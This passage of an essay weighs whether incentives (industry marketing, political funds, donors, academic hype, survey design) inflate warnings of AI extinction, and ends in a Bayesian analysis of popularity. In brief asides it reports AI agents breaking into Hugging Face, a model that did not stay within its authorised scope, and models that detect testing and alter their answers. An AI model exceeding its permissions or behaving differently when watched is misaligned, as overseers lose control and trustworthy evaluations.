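The habit of framing things as a crisis also affects people who complain about doom. In the comments on Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post "The Bloomer's Paradox" ("bloomers" think the world is doing better than doomers claim), one reader quoted the novelist who wrote *I'm Starting to Worry About This Black Box of Doom*. The title implies that the real doom is in people's perceptions, and the novelist admitted that he had framed even this as a terrible problem, because "That's what gets people's attention."

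Abrams warns that apocalyptic language about AI may be making political violence worse. Her main example is an attack in April 2026, when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The suspect had told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. A few cases can't show how much the language contributed. Like the language she warns about, her article about doomers turning violent is alarming enough to attract readers whether or not its argument is sound, though the attack it describes did happen.

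## Who gains from alarm and who gains from reassurance

An AI company may attract investors by describing its product as powerful enough to end civilisation, while an investor who wants fewer rules may pay to have the same fear dismissed. It is easier to find someone who gains from a message than to show that the gain shaped it. Showing that takes evidence that the person would have said something else with nothing to gain.

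### Extinction as advertising

According to the marketing account, AI companies talk about extinction because it helps them sell AI. Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, argues that the companies have to justify enormous investments and that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public. He says nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could kill everyone, and that such a technology also sounds capable of ordinary work such as handling emails.

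In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses "deep hype" for promises set so far in the future that nobody can check them now. He argues that such promises keep investors interested for longer than ordinary hype would, and that investors who fund projects that claim to protect humanity can present a risky bet as a moral duty. His evidence is what industry leaders have said and written, and he doesn't measure whether those statements brought in money.

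Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, coined the term "doom trolling" for companies that "solemnly describe the harms that their models will cause, while acting helpless". Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'* collects similar complaints from people in the technology industry. One is that if AI threatens civilisation, governments will trust only a few large companies to build it, which shuts out smaller rivals. Chongwei Chen, who runs the software company DataNumen, says he has seen executives openly call their AI safety posts "investor catnip". His account is the most direct evidence of a commercial motive, but it is second-hand and he doesn't name the executives. His own company is also much smaller than the ones he criticises.

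The marketing account doesn't fit well with the advertisements AI companies buy. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. His examples show AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If talk of extinction sold subscriptions, some of it would presumably have appeared in these commercials. Perhaps the companies save it for investors, but voters hear it too, and in an exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The account also can't explain where the doom narrative came from, since Bostrom and Hawking were not selling AI.

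### When warnings cost money

A company that warned of danger only because warnings were profitable would be unlikely to act on them at a loss. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Shelving it presumably lost OpenAI sales and gave rivals time to catch up, so the decision is fairly good evidence that OpenAI thought the model could cause trouble. It is much weaker evidence that anyone there feared extinction, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and the company could have wanted to avoid another break-in without believing that the model might kill anybody.

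Resignations are better evidence of what individuals believe. According to The Free Press Journal, Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, whereas other researchers who quit over safety had typically spent years in the job and already owned theirs. He kept his OpenAI shares, but accusing the company of recklessness could lower their value. He may still have gained professionally, since the attention his resignation attracted could help him start a career in AI safety advocacy. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that he told TIME he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027".

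Supporters of the marketing account can reply that withholding a product helps to sell AI by making the product look powerful, and that a researcher giving up shares helps by making the warning more convincing. Coxon wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio answers that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not".

But this reply changes the claim. If doom talk promotes AI whatever the speaker intends, no sacrifice can count against the marketing account, but the account also gives no reason to doubt the speaker's sincerity. It becomes a claim about selection, that AI companies tolerate sincere extinction warnings from their own people because the warnings do the business little harm, or even some good. That might explain why Hubinger could say publicly that Anthropic had no plan and still work there. It fits less well with Soares's and Coxon's complaints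 that insiders played down their fears, since people rarely hide a message that helps them sell.

### Political money

Leading the Future, the AI industry's best-known political fund, launched in August 2025 as a $100 million network to support AI-friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Fortune (2025) names its main backers as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. If big AI companies stoked fear to get rules that only they could afford to follow, they should also spend money on getting those rules, and this fund does the opposite.

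The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that Federal Election Commission filings showed only $50.8 million, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Some of the difference may have gone to the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million.

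Supporters of stricter rules had just as much to spend. Public First, which gets money from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put more than $63 million into the midterms by its own count, compared with at least $54 million from Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Alex Bores, who had drafted New York's AI law, lost a primary in the state in which Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

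OpenAI says that Brockman donates in a personal capacity and that the company does not direct the fund. Many people in Washington don't believe this, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. Either way, his donations are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies as a group use fear to get regulation. Anthropic fits the idea better. Amodei has urged other companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, as Anthropic is doing. A company might do this to burden its rivals or because it thought the danger was real.

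Public alarm seems to have made political spending less attractive to the industry. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). But Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) describes AI funds changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), which summarizes his analysis, reports that the two biggest AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. Brockman had also backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to a New York Times report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

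It isn't clear how much of this money went toward changing public opinion of AI. Obsolete compares Leading the Future with an earlier cryptocurrency industry fund, whose attacks on candidates never mentioned cryptocurrency. Attacks like these can frighten lawmakers without reassuring voters about the industry.

### Donors with shares in Anthropic

Grants to campaign groups are smaller. According to *Follow the Power*, a newsletter post by amuse that is critical of these groups, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants in 2025 of over $2 million to the AI Futures Project, about $1.6 million to the AI Policy Institute and about $500,000 to Encode AI. The fund is associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, who also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to AI safety work, took part in the same round.

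Substack writer Kevin Bass claims that doom stories raise the value of Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, and that the stake then funds more doom stories and METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the claim without endorsing it. Forbes put the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz replies that his foundation owns all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit. METR says it has never taken payment for assessing a particular company.

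The first step of Bass's theory is the weakest, because nothing Protos reports shows that doom stories make Anthropic more valuable. Some of the causes these donors support might well make it less valuable. The campaign group ControlAI wrote a British bill to ban superintelligence and advised on an American one, according to a TIME article quoted in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (Ji, 2026). Ji, who had to correct that headline, says the group's only publicly named funder is the man who led Anthropic's 2021 round. Unless the ban had a loophole Anthropic could use, it would stop the company from building what Coxon says it is racing to build.

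Campaign groups gain from alarm because frightened donors give more. But donors also choose groups that already share their fears, so a grant may only determine which worried people can afford to campaign full-time, without changing what anyone says.

### Newsrooms, video creators and sceptics

Upworthy's editors could get more clicks by making headlines gloomier, and editors who cover AI may have the same incentive. But only about one in 35 AI articles mentioned existential risk, a surprisingly small share if editors thought the subject attracted the most readers.

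Grants are a more direct way to influence coverage. Protos reports that Coefficient Giving, which works closely with Moskovitz's foundation, has awarded $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says its donors don't control its reporting. Coverage could still reflect donors' views if Tarbell picked journalists who already took extinction seriously. Someone could check this by comparing Tarbell-funded reporters' stories with those of their colleagues at the same outlets.

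The best-documented offers to video creators came from the industry's side. Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that China's progress in AI threatens Americans. They also approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and she wrote about it for WIRED, as Obsolete recounts. Build American AI chose the message before looking for people to deliver it, so money would clearly have shaped what a creator said. The message was also frightening, although Build American AI belongs to a network that opposes strict regulation.

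Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who works for an industry watchdog, also linked Build American AI to two seemingly opposed X accounts. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posted violent imagery and claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, a pro-industry group was behind some of the doom posts on X, perhaps to make people who fear AI look dangerous.

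The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which campaigns on extinction risk, has planned a similar push. When it hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement, it announced plans for "emotionally resonant video ads" and "strategic influencer collaborations". The announcement doesn't establish whether CAIS paid any influencers or what they said.

Sceptics also have audiences to please. Ed Zitron moved from public relations to podcasting and now predicts that AI will be technology's equivalent of sub-prime mortgages, according to Influence's *Ed Zitron* (2025). This is also a warning, but about a crash instead of extinction. His listeners presumably don't want to hear that AI is going well. Ng's account of how praise draws people into more extreme statements could apply equally to professional sceptics, though there is little evidence on whether it does.

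### Was the September wave organised?

Soon after Coxon resigned, several writers claimed that activists had staged the reaction. PJ Media (2026), a conservative site, published investigative journalist Parker Thayer's case for this. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive on the resignation 18 minutes before he announced it. The first three people to repost him with comments did so within 15 minutes, although his account had few followers, and all three worked for groups that campaign on AI risk. In 2022 he had also received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation.

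The Journal's timing shows that someone briefed the newspaper in advance, which is normal for a planned announcement. Coxon also told the Washington Post that he had asked about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post, though he said he did this afterwards. If the three campaigners were in that chat or had just read the Journal, that would explain their quick reposts.

More serious evidence concerns DEY, a communications firm that represents Yudkowsky. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) reports that the news site Pirate Wires obtained an email dated September 9 in which DEY tried to book an interview for Coxon, and that two people told the site the firm was working with him. On the same day, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and he replied, "Not at all," which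 was misleading at best if Pirate Wires is right.

However, the firm sent the email the day after Coxon's post, so the email doesn't contradict his narrower statement to the Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement beforehand. Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, points out that this wording doesn't rule out help from individuals or help that came later. RedState also says, without citing a document, that DEY had already booked interviews for Soares to coincide with Coxon's, which would mean the firm knew about the announcement in advance.

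These records support the claim that Coxon planned his announcement, that sympathetic campaigners helped spread it, and that he probably had a publicist within a day. They don't show that Anthropic's investors were behind it. Even amuse, who emphasizes Tallinn's grants, concedes that no document shows him directing a post.

Organised promotion can't explain most of the post's reach either. Obsolete argues that if a fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a much better image. That isn't conclusive, because a small campaign may have far more effect when people are ready to hear its message. But then we would also need to explain why they were ready to hear it.

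### Motive, sincerity and truth

Coxon could mean what he wrote even if his supporters planned every repost, since people also publicize beliefs they sincerely hold. Goertzel, an AI researcher who accuses the supporters of media manipulation, calls Coxon's fear "heartfelt".

Someone who gains from a claim can still be right. A roofer who tells every homeowner that their roof needs replacing gives the same advice whether or not the roof is sound, so his advice isn't evidence, but some of the roofs do leak. His motive is a reason to discount his word, but if he points to a water stain on the ceiling, the stain is as good a clue as it would be if a neighbour had noticed it. Leading the Future's donors gain from the claim that AI is safe, and campaign groups gain from the claim that it is dangerous. If gaining from a claim made it false, AI would have to be both dangerous and safe.

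People trusted Coxon partly because he had worked inside the companies, so his background matters. Goertzel argues that before Coxon worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, he belonged to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members fear extinction from AI. If so, he may already have had this fear when he joined, and his resignation is weaker evidence that he saw something alarming there. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." But he also told Axios that AI models now detect when someone is testing them and take this into account in their answers. Other researchers can check that claim by testing the models themselves, without relying on Coxon's word.

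## Whether academic careers and journals reward alarm

Many of the people who could check Coxon's claim work at universities. A professor may own no shares in an AI company but still needs publications, grants and a good reputation, and warning of disaster might be a quick way to get them. If academic careers reward alarm, experts' agreement that AI is dangerous is weaker evidence than it seems.

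### From reputation to citation

Sounding negative may help a researcher seem clever. For *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile rewrote two New York Times book reviews by the same writer, making a positive and a negative version of each, and asked 55 students to judge the anonymous reviewer. They considered the reviewer more intelligent and competent when the review was negative, according to The Dish (2014), but they also liked the reviewer less, according to the abstract in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*.

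But a harsh review is a criticism, not a warning, and both sides of the AI debate criticise. Coxon attacked two companies, and Ng attacks the extinction scenarios. If Amabile's result carries over, both seem more intelligent than someone who offers praise. A committee that appoints a professor can also read the candidates' work, and it has to work with whoever it chooses, so likeability probably matters more to it than it did to the students.

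Grant applicants have to persuade a panel that a problem is serious, which might reward alarm. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* examined 901,717 abstracts of successful applications to the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research agency. Of 139 promotional adjectives, 130 became more common between 1985 and 2020, and the share of abstracts with at least one rose from 72% to 97%. "Novel" gained the most, followed by "critical", "key" and "innovative". "Critical" could describe an emergency, but the others mostly advertise the research. The study also left out rejected applications, which may have used promotional language just as often, so it can't show that such language helps applicants win grants.

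Published research has also become more promotional. *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts* (Halvorson, Wong and Feeley, 2024) found at least one of the same adjectives in 67.0% of abstracts from 1985 and 92.5% from 2020. *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts* (Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte, 2015) found that the share of biomedical abstracts with a positive word rose from 2.0% to 17.5% between the late 1970s and 2014, while the share with a negative word rose only from 1.3% to 3.2%.

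If journals mainly rewarded alarm, negative words should have spread faster than positive ones. But the positive list included words such as "novel" and "unprecedented", which can also describe bad news, so a paper that described an unprecedented threat would add to the positive count. The word counts are good evidence that researchers increasingly promote their own work, but weaker evidence that they avoid frightening subjects.

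Universities exaggerate when they publicise research, although not always to frighten people. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original papers. About 40% of the releases gave more direct advice than the paper did, and 33% made stronger claims about cause and effect. Among releases about animal studies, 36% overstated what the results meant for humans, which may raise false hopes of a cure as easily as fears of a disease. News stories were far more likely to exaggerate when the press release did, but exaggeration did not clearly get a study more coverage.

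There is less evidence about citations. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* found that following half of the usual advice on writing abstracts, including the advice to be brief and clear, was associated with fewer citations. Citations may therefore reward some unexpected qualities, but this finding doesn't show whether alarm is one of them.

Academics sometimes spread alarm about their own profession. In *Is science really facing a reproducibility crisis, and do we need it to?* (2018), Daniele Fanelli noted that more and more papers described science as in crisis. He argued that the evidence did not show that unreliable research was dominating the literature or getting worse. If he is right, an alarming story can spread without enough evidence even among people whose job is to check it. But he didn't measure whether the story helped anyone's career, and a leading journal published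 his own reassuring article.

### The costs of drama

Climate science is a useful comparison. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, concluded that climate scientists had leaned towards caution in their predictions, rather than towards the alarmism sceptics have long accused them of. Assessments by the UN's climate panel had under-predicted at least some key features of global warming. Brysse and colleagues call this "erring on the side of least drama", and also find it in predictions of Arctic ozone loss. They suggest that scientific norms such as restraint and dispassion are among the causes, since a scientist who breaks them risks looking unscientific.

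They discuss selected cases, so they can't establish how often scientists err towards caution. Other climate scientists reject the stronger claim that the field badly underestimated the problem. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, one of them, Alexis Berg, says that projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. The two views are compatible if the projections were about right overall but slightly too low in places.

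The pressure toward restraint may be weaker for AI doom narratives than for the UN panel's reports. Those reports need the agreement of many authors, any of whom can ask for a blander sentence, while Soares and Yudkowsky needed only each other's agreement.

### From stigma to salaries

For years, the culture of AI research seems to have discouraged alarm about extinction. PauseAI quotes Clune on the danger to his career, and the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says it aimed to overcome the difficulty of voicing concerns about the most severe risks. Both organisations campaign on those risks, so they might overstate how hard it was to talk about them. But a 2016 survey, taken long before these warnings were common, gives their account some support. The median AI researcher who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, and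 respondents could give that number without telling colleagues.

People can now make a career of AI safety by applying for grants from funds like Tallinn's, joining groups such as METR, or working on safety at the companies building the systems. Safety researchers therefore have a reason not to conclude that the danger is negligible, since that would undermine the case for their jobs, just as people who build AI models have a reason not to conclude that it is intolerable. An employer can also affect what its safety researchers say. Mary Phuong, who works at Google DeepMind, encourages people to be suspicious of her because the company pays her, according to smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

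### What AI researchers say in surveys

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its founder, Katja Grace, has led four of them. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Answers collected | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or something similarly bad | Year by which machines have an even chance of beating people at every task |
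|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

In the last two surveys, the general question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People favor round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few respondents change their minds. The response rate also fell by a third, so a change in who answered could explain some of the rise.

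The researchers gave these answers 21 months before Coxon's post, so it can't have influenced them. Expert opinion didn't simply follow public attention before that, either. The median was 5% in 2016, when few people talked about AI doom, and the median for the general question was still 5% in 2023, the year of the extinction statement. This stability counts against the idea that researchers were caught up in a fashion, but because AI systems improved enormously over those seven years, it does little to show that they were following the evidence.

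Researchers disagree widely about the chance of AI doom. In the 2024 survey, a quarter put it at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. But about three-quarters gave at least 1%, a level of risk that would be alarming in air travel, so Hanania slightly overstates the disagreement when he concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. Still, readers can find an expert whose estimate fits almost any opinion they already hold.

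### How the wording changes the answer

Researchers in the surveys also answered two versions of a question about automation. In 2024, their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median date for machines that could do every occupation was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 56-year gap suggests that many respondents were giving an impression rather than a settled forecast.

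The extinction questions have a smaller problem of the same kind. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions. The median estimate was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, but 10% when the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

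The format of the answer may matter far more. AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which people first read examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that the result is extreme and that, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated it. She adds that researchers who meant a tiny probability but felt they had to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a good reply, but someone who had never thought about the question might still pick 5% as a polite way of saying "unlikely". Repeating the experiment with AI researchers would help settle this.

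Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to asking about extinction in this way. Grace notes that half of the 2023 respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. But she concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents may have been thinking of a future in which everyone survives but machines make all the important decisions. If so, a headline that reports the figure as the risk of extinction overstates what researchers said.

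Looser definitions produce more alarming results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that if the world carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But "catastrophic" included a million deaths, which is about 0.01% of humanity, or $100 billion in financial losses, even if nobody died.

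### Who answers

Low response rates raise a more serious objection, that worried researchers may be more likely to respond. AI Impacts tried to prevent this in 2023 by paying respondents $50 and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. The most persuasive evidence comes from researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, which can't be the result of activists rushing to take part.

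Grace is defending her own survey, and the check doesn't account for people who ignored the invitation because they think all AI forecasts are silly. Suppose that in 2024 researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. They made up 51% of respondents, so they would be about 34% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted. The median would fall below 10%, but a third of the field would still see a risk higher than most people would accept for a medical procedure.

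The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Portfolio reports that the surveys probably contain too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. Researchers at these companies might be more worried than academics because they see new models first, or less worried because worried people avoid working there.

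A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about other things. In 2024, 83% of survey respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. That survey's response rate was just 4%, according to AI Impacts, but the public also rarely brings up extinction unless a pollster mentions it.

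AI researchers also disagree about whether progress should slow down. In 2024, 34% said they would be most optimistic with faster progress over the next five years, and another 34% said slower. A newer poll had only 103 respondents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 the publication Cybernews found that nearly 40% of them favoured slowing development of the most advanced systems, while 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

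### Learning about the danger or looking for it

People who are already worried about AI are more likely to join discussions about its dangers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Even before it began, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported a figure of 5% for AI researchers in 2023. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and asked over two years later, but the main reason for the gap is probably that few people who think the danger is imaginary would attend such an event.

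The most visible experts are also self-selected. After Coxon resigned, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about 50%. Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more willing to talk, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are therefore good evidence only of what these 12 people think.

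Even so, people who choose AI safety as a career may not be as extreme as the Harvard audience. A 2021 survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, found that people working in AI safety and governance gave a median probability of about 10% for an AI-related catastrophe. The median AI researcher gave the same number three years later, although the questions differed.

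In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, which makes sense if learning about them makes people worry.

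But the same pattern would appear if learning had no effect. Suppose 20 out of 100 researchers are worried about AI. Half of the worried ones read up on AI safety out of concern, and a tenth of the others do so out of curiosity, giving 10 worried readers and 8 unworried ones. More than half of the readers are now worried, compared with about 12% of the non-readers, although nobody has changed their mind.

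Both processes probably happen. AI Impacts found that researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave risk estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't. This suggests the connection is weaker among researchers in general than in Field's small sample. A better test would be to pick researchers at random, have half read the main arguments on both sides, and ask everyone for an estimate some months later.

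### Who writes the arguments

Self-selection affects arguments as well as opinions. The forecaster Nuño Sempere argues in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no comparable community has put the same effort into finding arguments that it isn't. A newcomer will therefore find the case for danger longer, more polished and better defended against objections, and could easily mistake this for evidence that it is correct.

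The philosopher David Thorstad also criticises how such work is checked. On his blog, Reflective Altruism, he has written a long series arguing that effective altruists exaggerate existential risks. He objects that much of their case appears in blog posts and in reports by sympathetic organisations instead of peer-reviewed journals. Readers who share an author's conclusion may overlook a weak premise even if they catch minor errors.

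Believers often reply that critics haven't engaged with the arguments. Philip Trammell explains why this may be misleading in *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?* (2019). Suppose 1,000 people start reading a five-step argument, and at each step 40% of those remaining find it implausible and stop. The 78 who finish will know the argument best and nearly all of them will accept it, so the experts will look almost unanimous about something that 92% of readers rejected. The other 922 had little reason to write a rebuttal, since few employers pay people to explain why they dismissed an argument.

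This could happen in any field. Most volcanologists think volcanoes are worth studying, and they are still the right people to ask about an eruption. But volcanologists can learn that they are too pessimistic by comparing their forecasts with what volcanoes do, while nobody can check an extinction forecast against past human extinctions. Incidents like the Hugging Face break-in can test some steps in the argument, such as whether AI agents will exceed their instructions, but not its conclusion.

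The shortage of opposing arguments is also less severe than it was. Thorstad himself published *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) in a leading philosophy journal, so an academic can get credit for scepticism. The AI industry can easily afford to look for a good reason not to worry, and its failure to find one that convinces people like Christiano could count slightly in the pessimists' favour. But the industry-funded group Leading the Future has mostly bought political advertisements rather than funding a search for flaws in the pessimists' arguments.

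Sempere's point also doesn't easily explain why researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave a median of 5%. They can't have worked through a one-sided literature, although they may have picked up its conclusion from colleagues or films. Readers can also check whether a particular argument works, however one-sided the writers are. The bias matters most to people who don't have time to check and judge by how many clever arguments they have heard.

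## What popularity tells us about truth when alarm sells

People who don't have time to check the arguments about AI still have to decide how much weight to give their popularity. A hundred million views should count as evidence of danger if frightening posts spread mainly when there is something to fear, but they should count for very little if such posts spread anyway. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much difference this makes.

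### How far a popular warning should move a reader

The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The rule says:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reader gives a warning about AI a 10% chance of being true, and that such warnings become popular 40% of the time when they are true and 10% of the time when they are false. The likelihood ratio is then 4. Seeing that the warning is popular raises the reader's odds from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

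Now suppose a growing appetite for alarm raises these chances to 90% and 60%. True warnings are still 30 percentage points more likely to catch on than false ones. But the likelihood ratio has fallen to 1.5, so the odds rise only to 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%.

Some forces make warnings more popular without making their popularity less informative. If a new ranking algorithm doubled both of the original chances, to 80% and 20%, the ratio would still be 4 and the reader should still end up at 31%. The same would be true if news of a war crowded out other stories and halved both chances. A force that spreads doom narratives makes their popularity less informative only if it helps false warnings proportionally more than true ones. Very strong amplification can hardly avoid doing so, because no chance can exceed 100%, so a 10% chance can triple but a 40% chance can't.

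Audience sizes have more room to grow. Suppose true warnings get 40 million views and false ones get 10 million, and then an algorithm multiplies every audience by five. A reader who knows this can divide by five and still tell the two kinds apart, but a reader who continues to take any warning with over 30 million views seriously will now take both kinds seriously. Nobody knows the multiplier for a given post, and the gap between Coxon's audience and Sharma's suggests that it varies a lot.

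If people liked alarming claims so much that true and false warnings were equally likely to spread, the likelihood ratio would be 1. A reader who had raised their estimate from 10% to 31% because a post was popular should then return to 10%, not drop to zero. Even dropping to 1% would be justified only if false warnings were eleven times as likely as true ones to become popular. Perhaps false warnings have some advantage because people enjoy disaster stories most when they feel safe, as with horror films, but an effect that large would be remarkable.

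If nine in ten warnings of this kind are false, then at a ratio of 1, nine in ten of the popular ones are false too. So a list of popular alarms that came to nothing can't show on its own that popularity is a bad sign. It would have to be compared with a list of alarms that hardly anyone heard, and those are much harder to find.

### When nobody is alarmed

When alarm sells, frightening stories find an audience more easily, so a warning's failure to catch on is stronger evidence against it. With the original chances of 40% and 10%, true warnings fail to catch on 60% of the time and false ones 90%, so a reader who sees a warning fail should lower their estimate that it is true from 10% to about 7%. With the higher chances of 90% and 60%, true warnings fail 10% of the time and false ones 40%, so the estimate should fall from 10% to below 3%.

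Engineered pandemics and gray goo have caused much less public anxiety than AI. If alarm always sold, their failure to catch on would be evidence that these dangers are unlikely. That would be an odd conclusion to draw about an engineered virus, and it is easier to believe that audiences respond to some alarming claims more than others.

Popularity is also useful only as a clue to things the reader doesn't already know. Suppose true warnings about AI spread further only because dangerous systems cause incidents that get people talking, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Someone who has read the reports on the break-in has already counted that evidence, so the talk that followed adds nothing to it.

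### The most striking of a hundred arguments

Popularity affects which arguments people hear, as well as how many people hear them. Suppose 100 writers each produce an argument about AI and people share only the most striking one. It may be striking because it is strong, or because it has a good metaphor, a famous author or a mistake that nobody has spotted.

Smith and Winkler (2006) studied the same problem in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. An executive who picks the investment with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the analysts have no bias, because this choice favours investments the analysts happened to overestimate. In a textbook example in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, several options are all worth zero, but the estimates are typically off by one unit. The best-looking of three options will appear worth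 about 0.85 units, and the best-looking of 30 about two.

For arguments, which do differ in quality, a simple model is:

apparent strength = true strength + noise

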